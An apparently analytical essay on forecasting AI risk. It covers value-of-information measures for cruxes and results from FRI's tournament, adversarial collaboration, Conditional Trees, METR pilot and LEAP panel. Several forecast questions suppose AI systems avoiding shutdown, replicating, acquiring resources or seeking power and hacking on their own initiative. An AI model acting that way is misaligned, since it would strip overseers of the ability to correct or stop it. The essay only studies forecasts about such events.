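maximum VOI = −P(U) · log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) · log(1 − P(U))

The maximum value a question can have is the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is about U. When the forecaster gives U a 20% probability, the entropy is 0.217, so the value of the question about AI copying itself is 2.08% of the maximum. That is close to the median for the questions that the study's concerned participants found most informative.

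The maximum VOI depends on how certain a person already is. It is 0.244 for someone who gives a probability of 25% and 0.0034 for someone who gives 0.1%. Comparing their VOI directly would mostly show which of them was less certain to begin with.

Dividing by the maximum also changes which updates count as large. Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the KL divergence alone is smaller for the first change (0.00017) than for the second (0.0015). As a share of each person's maximum, the first change is larger, at 4.9% compared with 0.8%.

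The choice of measure matters when comparing sceptical and concerned forecasters. Suppose two people each see a 20% chance of some event. One would change their forecast of a catastrophe from 1% to 3.37% if the event happened and to 0.41% if it didn't, which is worth about 9.5% of the maximum. The other would go from 25% to 6.2% if it happened and to 29.7% if it didn't, which is worth about 5%. The second person's forecast could therefore fall by almost 19 percentage points, and someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might reasonably care more about that fall.

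### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer to C is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the gap by asking what each person would gain, in log score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains together gives the disagreement between forecasts p and q:

D(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = (p − q) · (log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)))

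VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after C resolves:

VOD = D now − (P(C) · D if C + (1 − P(C)) · D if not-C)

The two people usually give C different probabilities, so the researchers combine them into one for the formula. They convert both probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability.

In the main example, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. The question they condition on, C, is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. If it did, both would raise their estimate of extinction to 90%. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance, so her estimate would fall to about 0.1% if it didn't happen. Bob gives it a 44% chance, so his would fall to about 0.7%.

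Their disagreement is now 0.710. It would fall to zero if the growth came and to 0.005 if it didn't. The compromise probability of C is about 8%, so the expected disagreement is a little under 0.005, and VOD is 0.705. The largest possible VOD equals the present disagreement, so this question's VOD is 99.3% of the maximum.

The growth is more likely not to come. Alice and Bob would then both end up below 1%, where Alice started, rather than meeting in the middle. Bob would still think extinction about seven times as likely as Alice did, but the measure gives that difference little weight because both probabilities are so small.

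The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs:

| Pair | P(U) now | P(U) if C | P(U) if not-C | Compromise P(C) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 1% and 40% | 90% and 90% | 0.1% and 0.7% | 8% | Falls 99% |
| A pair who disagree about AGI | 60% and 1% | 60% and 60% | 60% and 0.4% | 50% | Falls 40% |
| An invented pair who agree about C | 1% and 40% | 4% and 90% | 0.25% and 27.5% | 20% | Rises 24% |
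| Blake and Yael | 0.2% and 22.9% | 0.22% and 30.5% | 0.2% and 19.4% | 22% | Falls 5% |

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. Learning the answer to a convergent crux reduces disagreement on average, but a particular answer can still increase it. In the second row, also from Rosenberg and colleagues, C is the arrival of AGI. One person is 99% sure AGI will arrive and the other is 99% sure it won't. Its arrival would bring them into complete agreement, but its absence would leave them slightly further apart than they are now.

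The third row matters most for people who share near-term forecasts. Both members of that pair give C a 20% chance. The gap between their forecasts is 39 percentage points now, and it would be 86 points if C happened and about 27 if it didn't, which again averages 39. Each person's forecast has to average out at its present value, so if both use the same P(C), the average gap can't change. The logarithmic measure is curved so that an uneven spread of gaps can only raise its average. If two forecasters give C the same probability, C's VOD is therefore zero or negative, whatever C is.

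Two forecasters can therefore have a convergent crux before 2030 only if they disagree about something observable before then. If they don't, a particular result might still bring them together, but they must give enough weight to results that would drive them apart to offset this. A bystander couldn't use any of these results to judge between them either, because both forecasters would have given each result the same probability, making its likelihood ratio 1.

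### One pair from the study

Blake and Yael are aliases for two participants, one sceptical and one concerned. Their C was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%.

A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. The question is convergent because both think "no" is more likely.

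Yael and Blake should expect different amounts of convergence. Yael's updated forecast must average 22.9% under Yael's own probabilities, and Blake's would barely move either way, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake considers a "yes" less likely than Yael does, so Blake should expect Yael's forecast to drop to about 21.1% on average and the gap to narrow to 20.9 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the gap should narrow by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. That percentage is correct for their logarithmic measure, but they applied it to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps by the compromise probability of 22% gives about 21.7 points, so the question narrows the gap by roughly one point rather than 1.2.

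### A limit on expected updates

A coherent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average, because anyone who expects that should already be more worried. One sceptic in the study told another participant that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the sceptic's own forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this meant the forecast might be too low, and proposed multiplying it by ten.

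The same reasoning limits how likely a large change can be. Someone who now gives an event probability P can give at most a P/x chance that their estimate will ever rise to a higher value x. A person at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1% and a 1% chance to ever reaching 10%. Similarly, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 50%.

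High forecasts have much more room to fall than low ones have to rise. A person at 25% can coherently assign a probability of up to 76% to dropping to 1%. If a study finds that sceptics expect to update very little, their low starting forecasts partly explain it, and they are not necessarily closed-minded.

A surprising result can have a large effect on a forecast even when the expected update is small. The study asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second far larger than the first. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. For someone with those numbers, the question has 0.7% of the maximum value. The question about AI copying itself has three times that value, although it would have moved its forecaster only from 20% to 28%. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events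 separately as "red flags", ranked by how much they would change a forecast if they happened, regardless of how likely they are.

Value of information (VOI) is therefore a good guide to which questions are worth watching, but not to what would change someone's mind. A government that wants to know what would alarm sceptics needs the list of red flags instead.

### Problems with the answers

All of these calculations depend on how forecasters answer when asked, "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030), what is your probability" of U. They can interpret the condition causally, by imagining that C happens and everything else stays the same, or evidentially, by considering what else would probably be true if C had happened.

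This can matter a lot for questions about regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts U at 20% and the chance of strict AI laws by 2030 at 50%. They think the laws would reduce the risk, so on the causal reading they might answer 15%. But governments would be more likely to pass such laws after something alarming had happened, so on the evidential reading the same person might answer 22%. Under the formula, the risk without the laws would then be 25% on the causal reading and 18% on the evidential reading.

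Only the evidential reading fits the formula, which treats C as something the forecaster learns. Based on participants' written reasoning, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of them read the question that way. The answers therefore do not show whether an event would be good or bad in itself. This is easy to miss. Will Aldred, a reader of the conditional-trees project, was surprised that its experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI first caused a smaller disaster, or "warning shot". He accepted that such an event would suggest AI was more dangerous, but pointed out that it could also push leaders to act. A single conditional probability combines both effects without showing the size of either.

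The researchers never asked for P(U given not-C), and calculating it from the other answers can magnify small errors. An error of one point in P(U given C) shifts the result by P(C)/(1 − P(C)) points in the opposite direction. If someone puts U at 25% and C at 80%, answering 26% for P(U given C) implies a 21% chance of U if C doesn't happen, while answering 28% implies 13%. Rounding to convenient numbers could easily cause that two-point difference in answers.

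Some sets of answers contradict themselves. Someone who gives C a 10% chance, and U a 50% chance if C happens, can't put U at 1%, because the first two answers imply that U has at least a 5% chance. The researchers asked participants to revise contradictions like this, and dropped six sets out of 647 that remained contradictory. They dropped another seven because the implied probability was exactly 0% or 100%, which they took to be mistakes. Few sets failed, but passing only shows that the numbers are possible together, and the researchers say some sets may have passed by luck.

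Answers could also change with more thought. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if the pair of escalating disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The group's median without any condition was 25% at the start of the study, so the disasters implied a higher risk in the shorter version and a lower risk in the longer one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

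People may not update as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. But during the two months of the study, politicians and the public began to pay more attention to AI risk, and several of these participants lowered their forecasts substantially, citing that attention as the reason. Conditional forecasters mostly can't learn from mistakes like this the way ordinary forecasters can when their questions resolve. A forecast conditional on C can't be checked if C never happens, and in this study U won't resolve until 2100.

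### Several cruxes at once

The study measured each crux separately, and the results can't be added up because two questions may largely overlap. For example, the researchers asked about METR's findings in a ten-minute version and an hour-long version, with slightly different wording, and knowing both answers would hardly be better than knowing one.

Other questions are worth more together than separately. Suppose that a catastrophe requires both a dangerous capability and a failure of safeguards, that the two are independent with a 30% chance each, and that catastrophe always follows if both occur. Knowing whether one of them will occur is worth 39% of the maximum. The two answers together are worth 100%, which is more than the 79% sum of their separate values. So even if no single near-term question explains much of a disagreement, ten of them together could still explain much of it.

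Measuring combinations of cruxes directly would take far more answers, because each combination of outcomes needs its own conditional forecast. Two yes-or-no cruxes have four possible combinations, and five have 32. A conditional tree needs fewer forecasts because it follows only a few of the paths, but whoever draws it has to guess which paths matter.

### Different pictures of a "yes"

Two people can also agree on the wording of C but imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who considers AI dangerous may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. They would seem to disagree about what a "yes" means for the future, although they might react identically to the same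 incident.

A "yes" to the question about METR's findings would have moved two participants' forecasts in opposite directions. Kim, a sceptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, because Kim thought an AI able to spread like a virus would be very frightening. Ume, a concerned participant, would have gone from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that evaluators would be unlikely to test a dangerous system so openly, and that a system that revealed these abilities would most likely share human aims. James, another sceptic, thought the abilities might be present "only barely".

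Under VOD, Kim's and Ume's answers would count as evidence of convergence, since a "yes" would bring them from opposite ends of the scale to 5% and 3%. But they are imagining incompatible events, so after reading METR's actual report, one of them might well decide not to update as promised. More detailed criteria would reduce the problem, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt this would eliminate it.

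### Using the other side's probability

VOI depends on the forecaster's own P(C), so it can hide how much a sceptic would learn if the other side were right about the near term. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest an alternative that weights one group's updates by the other group's P(C). This estimates how much the second group should expect the first to learn.

For a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1%, who gives METR's finding a 1% chance and would move to 1% if it happened, the question's VOI is about 0.00006. These inputs are close to the median sceptic's answers. Using the median concerned participant's 25% chance for the finding instead raises the VOI to 0.0015, or 24 times as much. In the study's results, this change moved the question from eighth to second among the sceptics' cruxes. The researchers point out that a large shift in rank is an opportunity for a bet, because one side expects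 the other to be more surprised than the other expects to be.

The exercise also shows how much of a disagreement comes from near-term forecasts. If the same sceptic accepted the 25% probability of the finding but kept both conditional forecasts, P(U) would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The concerned group's median for P(U) was 25%, so nearly all of the gap would remain. The two sides would still disagree about what follows from the finding, and they could not close the gap by agreeing on any probability for it.

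Combining answers from different people again raises the problem that they may have imagined different events. The concerned participants' 25% may include many mild results that barely meet the criteria, while the sceptic may have answered 1% with a much more alarming result in mind. If so, the combined figure overstates how much the sceptic would learn, because it applies the update for an alarming result to the probability of a mild one.

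## Studies that bring opposed forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run four studies in which people who disagree about AI answered the same questions. Three of them were mainly about whether AI will cause human extinction, or something close to it, by 2100, not about when very capable AI will arrive. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think such a catastrophe is unlikely. But these studies also collected many forecasts for the next few years, so they can show whether people who disagree about the risk by 2100 also disagree about what will happen by 2030.

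### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together more than 100 superforecasters and experts. The experts included AI researchers and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity. For several dates up to 2100, FRI asked how likely AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers were to have caused human extinction, or to have killed at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Participants worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

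The experts and superforecasters persuaded each other very little. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause the smaller catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every danger on the list, and the difference was largest for AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two groups often agreed about short-term AI developments. The example they give is not very convincing. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. In 2022, that was the difference between waiting eight years and waiting 13. (AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.)

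Readers and participants suggested reasons why the debate had changed so few minds. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another, Damien Laird, thought people had become less engaged over the months. FRI designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

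### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. FRI ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

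This selection made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament meant to encourage persuasion, and FRI chose them because their forecasts were still low at the end. The sceptics' median forecast at the start was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a much wider gap than between experts and superforecasters in the tournament.

Participants had far more time to consider AI than in the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Everyone debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The project produced 37 questions, 33 for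 ten-minute forecasts and four for hour-long ones.

By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised theirs, but several gave reasons unrelated to the debate, such as growing political interest in AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) doubts that misunderstanding was the main obstacle. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. However, a reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the one the concerned group had listed first, that human survival requires many things to go right.

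More time might not have brought the groups together either. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have done so.

### How far the groups agreed about 2030

Thirty-six of the 37 questions were about events by 2030. These are the two groups' median probabilities for some of them:

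| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car | 20% | 5% |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |
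| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (ten-minute forecast) | 40% | 1% |
| METR or a similar group finds the same (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
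| China and Taiwan are in armed conflict | 30% | 25% |

The two medians were within ten percentage points of each other on half of the 36 questions. But a gap of ten points matters much more when one forecast is near zero. The medians were within a factor of two on only 15 questions and differed by a factor of five or more on 14.

The sceptics considered reliable AI programming slightly more likely than the concerned group did, and AI solving a famous mathematical problem twice as likely. Their low estimates of risk therefore did not come from a general expectation that AI would stop improving. But they expected less progress in robotics, and they thought a sudden leap in efficiency, which both groups saw as a sign of AI improving itself, was much less likely.

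Most of the widest gaps concerned dangerous behaviour by AI and how governments would respond to it. Participants proposed these 36 questions in the hope of explaining their disagreement, so the questions are not a random sample of near-term forecasts. But they show that people who disagree about AI risk in 2100 can also disagree substantially about 2030.

Some of the gaps may only reflect how quickly people answered. One ten-minute question was whether the US would be implementing at least four of 12 AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 15%. The one-hour version required five policies, which is harder to achieve, yet the sceptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%, reversing the order of the two groups.

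The questions that best separate the two groups' near-term forecasts don't necessarily help in judging the long-term ones. If the US required testing by 2030, the likelihood ratio would be 8 to 1 in favour of the concerned group's forecast, compared with 4.5 to 1 in favour of the sceptics' if it didn't. Either outcome would be good evidence about which group had better predicted government policy, but the median participant in each group said that neither would change their forecast of existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in the same group's forecasts for 2100.

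### What would count as a "yes"

Most of the questions will resolve in 2030. An event that could still happen before the deadline cannot resolve as "no" early, so any early answer is likely to be a "yes". Seven questions cannot resolve early at all because they need a survey, a test or an economic statistic from around that year. For the others, the exact wording matters:

- **METR's finding.** METR or a similar evaluator has to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, shown in real conditions or a close simulation. One incident in which an AI escaped its developer's control would not be enough.
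- **Disabling an AI that seeks power.** This is much easier to satisfy. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and its developer must try to disable it after it does any one of seven things, including hacking on its own initiative. It need not harm anyone.
- **Famous mathematical problems.** The list consists of the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A panel must also agree that AI supplied the key parts of the solution. Other research results do not count, however impressive, and a claimed proof would not settle the question without the panel's agreement.
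- **Escalating disasters.** Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Under the detailed criteria, $1 billion of damage followed by $10 billion would also count, even if nobody died.

The last of these could resolve "yes" because of an event far milder than the disasters participants had in mind when they said how they would update. Anyone scoring the two groups in 2030 will need to look at what happened as well as the official answers.

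### Why the cruxes were weak

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about METR's finding was the best convergent crux, and that it was the strongest one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For Blake and Yael, the median pair, its answer would on average narrow their 22.7-point gap by only about one point.

Some other pairs expected to converge much more. The sceptic Flint gave the finding a 1% chance, and the concerned participant Riley gave it 55%. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question accounted for 23% of their disagreement. They disagreed much more about the near-term event than Blake and Yael did, so they had more to learn from its outcome.

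For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These were the superforecasters from the tournament for the sceptics, and five well-known AI alignment researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not move. Participants probably expected that someone whose reasoning they trusted would have a good reason for changing their mind.

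The groups could also agree on how likely an event was but disagree about its importance. Both gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. If nobody found a solution, which both groups thought far more likely, their forecasts would end up slightly further apart.

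Many popular topics were poor cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median participant in either group, including one about 4% economic growth. Some participants pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. The wording of other questions may have made them poor cruxes. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. But the median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast after seeing four peer-reviewed examples of it, which some considered easy to produce.

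A year of explosive economic growth would not necessarily settle much of the disagreement. The study's only question about a later date was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2071. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

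Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the questions about 2030 explained so little. Events before 2030 may reveal too little about the 70 years that follow. The sceptics' forecasts were so low that expecting large updates would have been inconsistent with them. Participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question, and the study may have missed better questions.

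The researchers also believe the groups had a more basic disagreement about which kinds of argument to trust. The sceptics gave more weight to historical precedent and expected major changes to take a long time. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In the earlier tournament, people more worried about one danger also tended to be more worried about others, which fits this explanation.

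A concerned participant called Teshi described one such difference. Sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about 97%. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and reach opposite conclusions. The sceptics' summary left out the argument behind the second method.

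Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum summary disputed this explanation. One said that a preference for multi-step arguments is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that it might otherwise be special pleading for a belief they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

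The first reader replied that a case is no more likely to be true because it is harder to make. If an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, that should count heavily against it. This point is weaker here because FRI chose the sceptics partly because they had remained sceptical. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has shown that they or anyone else can forecast technological change decades ahead.

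### A search for better questions

FRI's Conditional Trees study tested whether interviews could produce better questions than people usually ask about AI. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned the events the interviewees named into 75 questions. Eight people with superforecaster-level records then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100.

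The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

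The best platform question, about whether a project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, had 0.28% of the maximum possible value. The best interview question about 2030 had 3.55%, which was much higher but still left most of the uncertainty unresolved. It covered several ways AI systems might take away people's rights or freedoms on a large scale, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

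The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The interviewers were looking for informative questions, while people on forecasting platforms may choose a question because the event itself matters. Eight people gave all the ratings, and the process took a lot of work. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that researchers write only one or two questions per interview in future studies, and perhaps use language models to help.

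Superforecasters and experts again preferred different evidence. Superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Almost half of the topics the researchers identified in platform questions concerned the acceleration of AI, and only 7% harm from it. Popular forecasts of AI progress may therefore be a poor guide to what would change a superforecaster's mind about the risk.

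### Forecasts for 2100 and beyond

If 2030 is too early to separate the two sides, they might be expected to disagree more about later dates. On some questions in the adversarial collaboration they agreed more:

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A bad outcome from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
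| A bad outcome from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| A bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(The figures are medians, so the separate periods do not add up exactly to the total.)

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both sides were confident that it would arrive this century, but they disagreed by 405 years about when AI would replace humans as the main influence on events. Three of the 11 sceptics said AI never would.

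The two groups agreed about the milestone but disagreed about what would follow it, and the sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The remaining 5% of domains might include important work that still needs people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with the last few situations they need to handle. AI might also acquire physical skills much more slowly than intellectual ones. And companies or governments might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

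In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger interpreted the forecasts for the next 1,000 years as a disagreement mainly about timing. Both groups thought AI could well cause a disaster, but the sceptics expected it later. His interpretation is probably too simple, because a "bad outcome" could mean human extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being among survivors.

The two groups spread their probability very differently across these outcomes. For the years before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the separate bad outcomes add up to about 7.6%, of which extinction accounts for less than 0.1 points. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, of which extinction accounts for 15.5 points. If the pattern continues after 2100, the similar totals of 30% and 40% mostly refer to different disasters.

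The groups also disagreed about a less extreme catastrophe. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the groups' median forecasts were 32% and 1%. Their disagreement was therefore about more than whether a few people would survive.

### The 2025 pilot study

In August 2025, METR and FRI reported on a small study that dealt more directly with how fast AI will advance. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and predicted what would happen if it did.

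The researchers defined the acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A single benchmark can't easily compare models of very different ability, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge which models were equally capable, based on their economic value.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants were then asked what they would forecast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. A result on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027.

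METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The published medians support this only if AI can do them. Suppose a superforecaster held both of that group's median views and gave AI a 20% chance of succeeding at the projects. If AI failed, their forecast of acceleration would fall from 8% to 5.5%. An expert with the experts' median views and the same 20% would stay at about 20%. The gap would then grow from 12 percentage points to more than 14. Averaged over both outcomes, this increase would cancel out the narrowing that a success would bring.

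Some signs of progress left the groups divided. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some of the superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

The groups disagreed most about what an acceleration would do to society. METR and FRI asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. The experts mostly thought that such rapid progress would mean AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent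 the most extreme effects.

The researchers call these results only suggestive. Eighteen people took part, the experts were not representative of AI researchers, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably. Some participants also seem to have understood the threefold acceleration differently. If the experts were picturing AGI and some superforecasters were picturing faster ordinary improvements, they disagreed about the consequences partly because they were imagining different events.

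## What expert panels predict at short and long range

FRI also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in June 2025, and FRI plans to survey the same people about AI roughly once a month for at least three years. Some questions resolve within months and others not until 2100, so LEAP can test whether people who agree about next year also agree about the middle of the century.

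### Who takes part

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

Each survey has five or six questions. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, participants usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their own forecast. For an event, they give a probability. They also explain their reasoning. FRI pays every participant and awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

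FRI looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed a survey. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 14% and 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely changed the results, but it can't correct for anything FRI didn't measure, such as how closely people follow AI.

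To compare two groups, Murphy and colleagues imagine drawing one person at random from each:

δ = P(the expert's forecast is higher) − P(the expert's forecast is lower)

A δ of 0 means neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and a δ of 1 means every expert's forecast is higher than everyone's in the other group. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of 68 forecasts. Superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69% and expected less progress in 26%. The four kinds of expert hardly differed from one another, so an expert's field does little to explain whether their forecast is early or late. Each kind included only about 70 to 120 people, though, so the comparisons could have missed small differences.

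### Three distances

In spring 2026, LEAP asked about two levels of time horizon and about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians in June:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most panelists agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | — |

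(The June summary gives no AGI date for the public.)

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts throughout, with median dates two years apart for eight-hour tasks and three years apart for AGI. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was only slightly lower than the experts', but its date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later.

The experts' first two answers are hard to reconcile. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require it to double about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, more than two years before the experts' median date. The same calculation for the public gives the end of 2027, about nine years before its median date. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is much closer to the date their short-term forecast implies.

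Many participants may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered each question without checking whether their answers were consistent. The medians alone don't show which, but they do show that two groups can give nearly the same forecast for December and still expect very different progress afterward.

The first forecast soon looked too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and a horizon 13% longer would exceed the superforecasters' median. The forecast question is about the longest horizon, so later models can only raise the answer unless METR revises its estimates. But METR may measure a new model late or not at all, so the final figure will depend partly on which models it tests. If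 the horizon doubles every seven months, as the experts' forecast implies, 3.1 hours in May would become eight hours in early 2027.

FRI counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The forecasts are for when most panelists will *agree* that such a system exists, which could be some time after a company builds one.

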